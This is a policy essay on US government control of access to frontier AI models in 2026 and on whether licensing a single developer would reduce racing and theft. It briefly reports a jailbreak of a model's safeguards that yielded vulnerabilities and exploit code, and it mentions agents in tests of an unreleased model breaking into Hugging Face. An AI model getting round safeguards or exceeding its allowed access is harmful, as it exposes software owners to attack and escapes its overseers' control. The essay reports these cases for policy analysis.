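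The savings from adding a second supplier are hard to measure, mainly because nobody can observe what the single supplier would have charged. Analysts usually project its earlier prices forward, and a small change in how fast they assume prices would have fallen can turn an estimated saving into a loss. Some studies also leave out the cost of setting up the second supplier. Officials tend to add a second supplier for products that are simple or that they buy in large numbers, so the results may not apply to a complicated product with few orders.

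The saving needed to justify a second engine for the F-35 fighter depended on which costs analysts counted. In 2007 GAO calculated that a second manufacturer would repay the remaining investment if competition saved 10 to 12 per cent, counting savings on decades of maintenance as well as on purchases. IDA calculated that the saving would have to be about 40 per cent if competition affected only engine purchases. The Pentagon cancelled the second engine in 2011, so neither estimate was tested.

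A second source can bring better terms and protection against faults, as well as lower prices. In 1984 the Air Force, unhappy with the reliability of Pratt & Whitney's fighter engines, gave General Electric about three-quarters of that year's order. It got better warranties from both companies, and a fault in one engine could no longer ground every fighter. A study of prices alone would not measure these benefits. The protection against faults is greatest when the suppliers' designs differ, as those of the Vulcan and Falcon 9 rockets do, because companies that build from the same drawings can share the same flaw.

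### Terms and outcomes

| Case | Main terms | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| English gunpowder, 1588–1641 | Fixed price and monthly quantity; short contracts | Deliveries collapsed after the crown fell behind on payments; Parliament opened the trade |
| RCA, from 1919 | Limit on foreign shareholders; naval officer without a vote | Ownership stayed American; an antitrust settlement in 1932 broke up the combination |
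| COMSAT, from 1962 | Presidential directors; rate regulation; no expiry date | Worldwide service by 1969; privileges at home lasted until 2000 |
| EOSAT, from 1985 | Right to set image prices; continued subsidy | Revenue fell far short; Congress reversed the policy in 1992 |
| USEC, from 1993 | Annual reports; power to appoint another agent | All the Russian uranium arrived; no plan for a replacement; bankruptcy in 2014 |
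| GLE, from 2006 | Exclusive contract with Silex; government secrecy inspections | Licence for a Kentucky plant in 2026; no commercial production yet |
| BioPort, from 1998 | Sole-source contract; separate safety regulator | Price per dose rose 144 per cent; renovated plant won approval in 2002 |
| ULA, from 2006 | Cost audits; order on fair treatment of other firms; annual chance for newcomers | Very reliable launches at rising cost; competition from 2015 |

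## Government control of access to frontier AI models in 2026

In most of the earlier cases, a government decided which company could supply a technology. In 2026 the United States left companies free to develop frontier models but increasingly helped decide which customers could use them first. The government treated development, release and use differently.

### Testing agreements and Executive Order 14409

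By May 2026 the largest American developers had agreed to let the government test their models before release. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI made agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments of whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological or chemical weapons. The agreements were voluntary, and CAISI had no permanent legal standing.

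President Trump went further on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order concerns models that are very good at cyber tasks, such as finding weaknesses in software. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which of them count as "covered frontier models", using a secret test. Officials had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could:

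- ask the government whether a model still in development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners

The order therefore describes three stages of access, first for the government, then for selected trusted partners, and then for everyone else. The 30-day limit applies only to the first stage. The order sets no limit on how long the trusted partners may have a model before the public gets it.

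Section 3(c) of the order does not allow that section to be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* accordingly describes the order as expanding voluntary oversight without establishing formal licensing. That reading is fair, but the disclaimer doesn't limit departments' powers under other laws, which the order expressly preserves. Companies also can't enforce the disclaimer in court, because the order creates no legal rights. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of its powers under other laws.

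### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of organisations could use it for defensive cybersecurity through its Project Glasswing programme. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak") and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

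After the government learned of Amazon's report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic on 12 June not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which draws on a copy of the letter that Bloomberg obtained. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, because export law can treat sharing controlled technology with them as a "deemed export".

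Anthropic received the US government's directive at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including American customers, whom the directive did not require it to cut off.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, published on Mondaq by lawyers at Mayer Brown, identifies two new legal claims in the letter. The first is that an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, is controlled technology, which the department had never claimed before. The second is that letting foreigners use software over the internet is an export, contrary to the department's advice to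 companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it had none.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. Members of Congress questioned it in a letter to the Commerce Department, calling it a significant new use of export controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the directive and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

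It is hard to judge whether the jailbreak was serious enough to justify this. Anthropic tested several less capable models and said that they could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could produce the same attack code. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but Lutnick's letter contained no technical evidence to the contrary. The administration complained that Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised the problem, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic then trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though the filter also blocks more harmless requests.

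A rule based on nationality would leave much of the danger in place, because American criminals can use a jailbreak as easily as foreign ones. Such a rule makes more sense against foreign intelligence services, and the export rules that Lutnick cited cover military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. The Mayer Brown lawyers thought the models' reported abilities gave that concern a factual basis, but they knew of no precedent for using it to require licences for every foreigner in the world.

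### Approved customers for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex to a second letter. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) puts the number at more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could also use the model. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

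The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, so Mythos 5, the version with weaker safeguards, came back first. Officials knew who would be using Mythos 5, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5. The decision shows that the government was now judging customers as well as models.

OpenAI released its own new models the same day, under similar limits but without a directive. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the company had shown the government its plans and, at the government's request, was starting with a small group of trusted partners, whose identities it had shared with officials. OpenAI planned a general release within weeks. It objected to such a process becoming the default, saying that it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and ordinary users. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees much the same in a memo quoted in Axios' *Trump administration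 asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

The government's request to OpenAI therefore had roughly the same effect as its legal order to OpenAI's main competitor. Outsiders can't know whether OpenAI felt free to refuse, two weeks after that competitor had lost its newest products in one evening. The order can't fully explain OpenAI's compliance, though, because a source told Axios that the company had been working with officials on the release before the order was issued.

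The government lifted the export controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned only to the approved American organisations, even though the legal order behind that restriction had ended. Anthropic continued to discuss other American and foreign partners with the government.

Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to important new models and their safeguards, to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and to supply staff and computing power for government research. A regulator might have put the same terms in a licence, but the licence would also have specified what the company could expect in return.

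### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the August deadline and went over it with companies on 4 August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that officials did not plan to publish the framework. The executive order requires secrecy for the test of cyber skills but not for the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official who, when asked about this, said that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

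Public information about the framework comes mostly from unnamed people who attended the briefing or heard about it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the framework covers closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) that are state of the art and pose a national security risk. One source told her that officials had not clearly defined what counts as state of the art or as a national security risk. Developers would submit models that were nearly ready for launch, and officials from several agencies would review them.

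During the review, the model would stay in a secure environment with detailed records of who used it, and the developer's own employees would have limited access. This could be the framework's most useful safety measure, because a model can do harm before it has any customers. OpenAI researchers traced a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face to agents (AI programs that act on their own) taking part in tests of an unreleased model. A list of approved customers would not have prevented the break-in, and neither would a review just before launch if the break-in happened months earlier.

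The framework appears to exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These include models from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which worry the US government most. American open-weight developers may gain by avoiding the review, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A month later, Conner still could not determine which models the framework covered or whether developers could share them with foreign governments (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

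### The position in December

In late September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Officials met the signatories on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the companies as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By the end of the year, each is to have an internal team and an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027, a committee of independent directors should review the company's compliance with the accord. None of these terms limits who may train or sell a model.

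Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November and kept the division between the two versions. Fable 5.2 is generally available, and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2.

| Step in 2026 | Who may develop | Who may release | Who may use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | Anyone | Anyone; early government access is voluntary | Developer and government may choose early users together |
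| Directive to Anthropic, 12 June | Anyone, but Anthropic's foreign staff need a licence to use the two models | Anthropic needs a licence to serve foreigners | Americans in law; nobody in practice |
| Second letter, 26 June | Anthropic's foreign staff regain access to Mythos 5 | Anthropic may supply Mythos 5 to listed organisations | More than 100 American institutions |
| GPT-5.6 preview, 26 June | Anyone | OpenAI limits its release at the government's request | A small group known to the government |
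| Controls lifted, 30 June | Anyone | Anthropic may release both models | Everyone for Fable 5; approved American organisations for Mythos 5 |
| Framework, August | Anyone | Anyone; review of up to 30 days is voluntary | Trusted partners first; no published list |
| Accord, September | Anyone; six companies promise internal controls | No new limit | No new limit |

None of these steps gave a company the exclusive right to develop frontier models. The directive of 12 June came closest to controlling development, because it kept Anthropic's foreign employees away from the company's newest models. OpenAI, Google and other developers could continue as before. The government's actions mainly gave some customers access before others. The arrangement is not a qualifying licence either, because no published standard entitles a developer or a customer to approval.

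### Why officials want a say over customers

The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* describes a CNBC report that the partner lists for Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, would now need explicit government approval through a scheme called Gold Eagle. A White House official denied to CNBC that the administration approves releases and said that companies take part voluntarily.

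The denial and the report can both be accurate, because approving a customer is different from approving a release. No general rule required developers to get permission before launching a model. But officials had shown in June that they could stop a release three days after launch, and any company planning a release would have to take that into account.

The order's main argument for giving some organisations early access is defensive. A model that finds unknown weaknesses in software can help criminals exploit them, but a power company that gets the model first has time to repair them. The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get such tools, since these organisations are unlikely to have large security teams. This is a good reason for early access, but it works only if the right organisations are chosen.

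The government may also know things about customers that a developer does not. Semafor reported American concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission argued similarly about laser enrichment, saying that companies lacked the intelligence information needed to assess how their projects might help weapons spread. Benno Kass, a Commerce Department spokesman, defended the two weeks of restrictions as a quick way to protect security while keeping the country's lead in AI.

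### Secrecy, favouritism and foreign users

Officials have a reason to keep the cyber test secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them. This reason doesn't apply to the rest of the framework. Without revealing the test, the government could publish the timetable, each side's duties, the grounds for choosing trusted partners and a way to appeal. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that companies left out of the briefing could find it hard to decide whether to join. They would be agreeing to terms that their larger competitors had already read.

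Stan (2026) made this argument in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, published in September, when a coalition from the left and right was asking the White House to publish the framework. Officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Early access could also favour some customers over others. A security company with Mythos 5, for example, could offer a service that its competitors couldn't match. Congress required equal access for every authorised telephone company when it chartered COMSAT in 1962, but the 2026 order contains no such requirement.

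The critics disagree about what should replace the framework. Adam Thierer of R Street, quoted by Nolan, called it a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. The Center for American Progress also called it de facto licensing and warned that Trump could use control of frontier models to reward friends and punish enemies. It wants Congress to pass rules with clear procedures. Anthropic wants a transparent law, based on technical facts, that lets the government block unsafe releases.

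The James Madison Institute warned of a danger to free speech. If a company can't earn money from a model until officials approve it, the officials can demand concessions, and an administration might ask for changes to what the model tells people about politics. The argument is strongest against mandatory review. Under a voluntary framework a company can refuse, though after June it might worry about the consequences. None of the known terms concerns a model's opinions.

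Foreign users have the least protection. European officials complained to Semafor about their new dependence on decisions in Washington, and it was unclear in August whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. Mondaq's *License To Model* warned companies outside the United States that they could lose the most advanced versions of tools they relied on. Users worldwide lost Fable 5 without warning, though for less than three weeks, which limits the harm so far. A foreign hospital or bank can reasonably conclude that it needs a second supplier, perhaps a Chinese one, and that would weaken the American lead the order is meant to protect.

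### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In a separate dispute, Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept restrictions. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk in March. Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth outlined a six-month phase-out of its tools in government, Tom's Hardware reports, and a federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian".

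The courts then ruled differently on two designations made under different laws. In August a federal court in California held that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

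The government's argument has some merit, because a military that relies on a model depends on whoever can change it or switch it off. But any developer that maintains its own models can do this, so the argument doesn't by itself explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic. Officials may have thought Anthropic was more likely to do it, and their evidence would have been the company's demand for restrictions. The California court considered that demand speech and thought the government was punishing Anthropic for it.

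Because the cases involve different laws, both rulings can stand. Developers can learn little from them about how safe it is to disagree with the government. A court may protect a company from officials who punish its views, but defer to officials who describe the same disagreement as a security risk. An administration that controlled access to models, as well as its own purchases, would have more ways to pressure developers.

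Government departments also differed in how they treated Anthropic. Three months after the Pentagon's designation, Lutnick approved Mythos 5 for institutions that included government agencies. The two judgements are compatible, since software can be useful for finding security holes but a poor basis for weapons. But they show that a company's standing can depend on which official is deciding.

### Approval powers in Congress

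By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating frontier models, none of which has become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

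| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Main approval power applies later, at release | Evaluators inside companies; possible limits on the growth of capabilities |
| Release | Needs approval first | Government may block dangerous models |
| Sole right for one company | No | No |

The difference matters most when a regulator is slow or short of staff, because a delay keeps a model off the market if the developer needs approval but lets it out if the government has to act to block it. Requiring approval is therefore safer when a release could do great harm, but it brings back the risk that officials approve one company and leave its competitors waiting. A deadline for decisions and a duty to explain refusals would reduce that risk.

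The SAFE AI Act draft extends to training. An evaluator inside the company could see a dangerous model before anyone outside used it, which isn't possible with a review at launch. But limits on capability growth could protect the leading company by stopping others from catching up. That would depend largely on whether the limit applied to every company at the same level of capability or restricted how fast each could improve from its starting point.

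The third proposal, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, would set no binding federal safety standards. Trahan told Nolan that AI governance should be in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned", rather than inside the national security services. All three bills would move AI governance toward a civilian agency by using the Commerce Department, but Lutnick's letters show that a civilian department can also act quickly and with little explanation.

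### Whether the cost of qualifying could leave one developer

A law could be open to every company and still leave only a few able to meet its requirements. Suppose the market for frontier models yields a total of V a year before fixed costs, which n equal developers share. Each spends T on training and F on qualifying for a licence. They can all cover their costs only if:

n ≤ V / (T + F)

Take V as 1,200 and T as 200, both invented figures.

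| Cost of qualifying (F) | Developers the market can support |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 100 | 4 |
| 200 | 3 |
| 400 | 2 |
| 500 | 1 |

In this example, the field shrinks to one developer only if qualifying costs more than twice as much as training, but a much smaller cost would remove half of the developers. The formula also leaves out price competition, which would reduce the total and leave room for fewer companies.

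The known costs of safety work in 2026 do not look large enough to create a monopoly. OpenAI used more than 700,000 A100 GPU-hours to search automatically for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which would cost about $1.4 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Staff are probably a greater expense. Anthropic doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before launch by moving staff from other teams, which a company with 20 engineers could hardly have done. Companies would also have to pay for secure facilities, auditors and the computing power that officials use for tests.

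Delay could hurt a small company more than any of these. If a model earns most of its income in the six months before a better one replaces it, a 30-day wait costs about a sixth of that income. Large and small developers would lose the same share, but a start-up that depends on borrowed money might run out before the wait ended. Less famous models could also be held up if reviewers had time for only a few and took the most famous ones first.

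Five developers had agreed to CAISI's tests by May, and six companies signed the September accord, so the voluntary arrangements have not reduced the field to one company. But this is not evidence of what would happen under a mandatory licence, because companies that found the voluntary terms too expensive could stay out.

Some requirements would exclude companies no matter how much they spent. Anthropic could comply with the June directive because Mythos 5 and Fable 5 ran on computers that it or its partners controlled. A developer that has published a model's weights can't withdraw the copies or limit them to approved customers. If a law required developers to be able to do so before releasing a model, every open-weight developer would have to change its business or stop competing at the frontier, even though the law didn't name a favored company.

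## Would one licensed AI developer reduce racing and theft?

Some plans for governing AI would give one company the sole right to develop frontier models, though no US government action in 2026 did so. Supporters hope that licensing only one developer would stop rival companies from rushing out unsafe models and make it harder for spies or criminals to steal model weights.

Under such a plan, only one developer in a country or alliance would be licensed to train the most capable AI models. It would do the pre-training, the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires general abilities from huge amounts of data. Other companies could still fine-tune its models, training them a little further for a particular job such as reading X-rays, and compete to sell the results. They could also train weaker models of their own.

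The licensee might be an existing company, a merger of several companies, or a partnership with the government. Requiring every developer to get approval for a large training run would not create a single licensed developer if regulators could approve more than one.

### Hadshar and Davidson's verdict

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, compares having one Western developer of artificial general intelligence (AGI) with having several. AGI means AI that could do nearly all intellectual work as well as people can, but most of the paper's arguments also apply to frontier models.

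Hadshar and Davidson found it very unclear whether a merger would be good or bad, but their best guess was that it would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They thought how well either arrangement was run mattered more than the number of developers.

They also listed ways their guess could be wrong. The government might be able to protect one developer from theft but not several. Regulation might fail to restrain competing companies, or China might lack the computing power to respond to an American merger. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 per cent, lower than many people in the field would put it. Someone who thinks the risk is much higher has more reason to accept concentrated power in return for a slower race.

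### Why rivals might cut corners

The racing argument has three steps:

1. Developers that fear falling behind spend less time and effort on safety.
2. A single licensed developer has no domestic rival to fear.
3. It can therefore take more care.

People who run the leading AI companies accept that commercial pressure is a problem. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a commercial "race to the bottom" can worsen the risks of AI, and called for developers to improve their models more slowly. The heads of OpenAI and xAI publicly agreed, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

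Amodei's motives may be mixed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public, and that a slowdown can help the leader stay ahead. Karpf doubts that the industry should regulate itself, but still agrees with Amodei that the race is dangerous.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a mathematical model of how rivalry affects safety. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is:

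c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works properly with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

µ measures how much skill matters. A team can gain at most 1 point by giving up all its precautions. If µ is 10, the gaps in capability between teams are usually much larger than that, so skipping precautions rarely changes who wins, but it often does if µ is 1.

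Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when se/µ equals 1/n, which gives:

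s = µ / (en)

If µ is at least as large as en, the teams choose complete safety. If µ and e are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 when there are two teams and 0.2 when there are five, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues also gave formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. These are the results at the highest enmity, e = 1:

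| What each team knows | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 10 | Five teams, µ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger. The exception in the table is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take large risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams.

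Knowing more about rivals can also make the race more dangerous. In the model, when everyone's capability is public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead over the runner-up allows. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on a general index of AI capability in October 2026. Taken literally, the model predicts that two tied developers would take no precautions. But both companies put a lot of staff or computing power into safeguards that year, so the model must leave out some of their reasons for doing so.

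### What the model assumes

The results compare two teams with five, but the proposal is to have one. A lone team in this model would choose complete safety, because the only drawback of precautions is falling behind rivals. A real company also loses income while it tests a product, and may misjudge the danger. USEC, the only American buyer of Russia's weapons uranium, still had a financial reason to buy less of it. The model therefore gives no evidence that a monopolist would be careful.

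A licence would still leave more than one team in the world. Suppose there are five American developers and one Chinese developer, and the Americans merge. If no team knows any team's capability and µ is 1, the chance of disaster depends only on enmity (e) multiplied by the number of teams (n). At an enmity of 1, going from six teams to two lowers that chance from 83 to 50 per cent.

But a merger could also raise enmity. American companies may not mind much if another American company wins, whereas two national projects might each see the other's victory as a catastrophe. If average enmity is 0.3 with six teams and 1 with two, the merger raises the chance of disaster from 44 to 50 per cent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a merger could make things worse if it turned a commercial race into a national one.

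The model also assumes that one winner takes everything and that the race happens only once. Companies in 2026 release new AI systems every few months and can learn from each other's accidents and correct mistakes, though this would not help if the first serious mistake was irreversible.

### When competition rewards safety

Competition can also push companies to be more careful. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that rivals have a reason to look for faults in each other's systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon, which has its own AI models, found the way around Fable 5's safeguards. A sole developer would have fewer outsiders with the skill and motive to find such faults.

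Companies also compete for staff. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few recruits do this, other companies almost always take more interest in the practice, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. In September 2026 Amodei proposed letting independent evaluators work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. OpenAI soon said it would do this, although a public promise is weaker evidence than a change in how a company works.

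Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front for others to copy it, so it speeds up the race it wants to make safer. He also considers its standards far too low. If he is right, rivals that match them are still not safe. Competition probably does most to fix faults that customers notice, such as a model that deletes their files. Customers can't easily reward a company for preventing a rare disaster, because they see no difference until one happens.

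### Slowing several companies by law

A government could slow the race without licensing only one developer. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that every developer might need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model. If the same limit applied to everyone, no company would fall behind its competitors by waiting.

Amodei wants to slow several companies at once. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan, which begins with the evaluators inside each company. AI companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast their models improve, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Amodei conceded that some of this would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.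 In November, he set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

A single developer could slow down without negotiating with domestic rivals or checking whether they were cheating. This would be an advantage if regulation proved too slow or too weak. By early December, none of the three major bills in Congress had become law. Hadshar and Davidson admitted that good regulation is hard in such a new field.

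But the same government that failed to regulate several companies would have to supervise the single licensed one. President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. An administration with that view would probably push the merged company to go faster.

Some rivalry would continue inside a single developer. For example, two teams might compete for the same chips, and each might skip tests to show results first. A chief executive can order both to stop, which nobody can do with two independent companies, so internal racing should be easier to control if the company's leaders want to control it.

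### How China might respond

A merger could reduce racing with China by making American development faster, since one developer could use all the computing power that several now divide between them. The further ahead the United States is, the less it needs to hurry, so the merged developer could use part of its larger lead for testing.

Figures on AI chips give this some support. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China. If five American developers split the US total equally, each would have about 14 per cent of the world's supply, not much more than China. A single developer with the entire US total would have about seven times as much as China. The difference would be smaller in practice, because many of these chips serve customers or belong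 to companies that don't train frontier models.

China could merge its own projects in response, although its shortage of chips limits how fast it could develop AI. If it also had five equal developers, each would have 2 per cent of the world's supply, and an American developer would have about seven times as much as a Chinese one. If both countries merged their developers, the ratio between their largest projects would stay the same.

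Hadshar and Davidson give other reasons why an American merger might not increase the lead. A large, bureaucratic project could be slow, and fewer developers would try fewer ideas. China might try harder to steal the model weights or to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. They expect a merger to intensify the race with China, but they aren't sure.

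The Chinese reaction to Amodei's proposal suggests they may be right. Alberto reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony" in AI. If a plan to slow several companies drew that response, a government-backed monopoly is unlikely to look friendlier. But a hostile editorial doesn't show that Chinese developers would speed up, and they may already be going as fast as their chips allow.

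A larger lead also helps only if the developer is willing to use it to pause for safety. If Congress created the developer to beat China, politicians would find it hard to defend a pause when safety required one. The pause could not be long either. A developer with a three-month lead that stopped for six months would end up three months behind, unless Chinese developers depended on its new models for their own progress.

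### Guarding one set of weights

The secrecy argument for dealing with a single firm also applies to model weights. A single developer would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to spend on each. It would also probably work closely with the government, which could protect the developer as it protects military secrets.

But Hadshar and Davidson expect a merged project to attract more serious attacks, perhaps earlier, before its defences are ready. By the leak formula, these attacks would have to raise the project's own risk nearly fivefold to cancel the benefit of replacing five companies. Some weaknesses also grow with the number of employees and buildings, so a merged project larger than all the companies it replaced could be easier to break into.

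The government could instead protect several companies, or bar them from training frontier models until they met its security standards. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already inspects every company with a uranium enrichment licence. Hadshar and Davidson saw no reason in principle why the government couldn't secure several AI developers, but said they were not security experts. AI companies are harder to protect than an enrichment plant in one respect, because they have to run their models for millions of customers as well as store them.

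The effect on theft probably depends on who the thief is. Better security would stop many criminal groups and smaller states, since they have limited skills. China has far more resources and would have a stronger reason to attack a single American developer. Hadshar and Davidson therefore thought a merger was more likely to keep model weights from weaker thieves than from China.

The risk of theft would depend largely on how other companies adapted the models. Hadshar and Davidson describe a design in which the central project does only pre-training and safety testing, and must give several private companies access to models close to its best. If the project sent copies of the weights to five companies, six organisations would hold weights worth stealing. It could avoid this by keeping the weights on its own computers and letting the companies fine-tune and sell the models from there, but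 the companies would depend on it for every sale.

Secure weights would not prevent all copying. In distillation, a smaller model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, so a rival needs only a customer account. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, scores well on popular tests but poorly in cyber skills and mathematics, which could mean it relied on distillation, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Chinese developers often face that accusation. A single developer could make distillation harder by selling less access, but this would also limit honest customers.

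### Excluding companies that are already at the frontier

No commercial satellite system existed when Congress created COMSAT, but a government that chose a single AI developer now would have to take business away from companies that already have frontier models. In September 2026, Alberto thought other companies would struggle to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. By late October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, slightly behind the two leading models, according to Mantell and Stewart. Officials who had licensed one developer in September could have shut out Google just before it caught up.

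The government could buy the other companies' frontier projects, force a merger or forbid further training above some level. It would probably need a new law, and the companies would have good reason to challenge it in court. Domestic enforcement should be easier than with most software, because training a frontier model takes so many chips in large data centres that a company could hardly hide it.

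Like a high cost of qualifying for a licence, rising training costs could reduce the number of developers, but Hadshar and Davidson doubt they would leave only one.

### Models that anyone can download

An American licence could not withdraw the open-weight models that people have already downloaded, and the best of these are only months behind the closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag using an index of test scores from the company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

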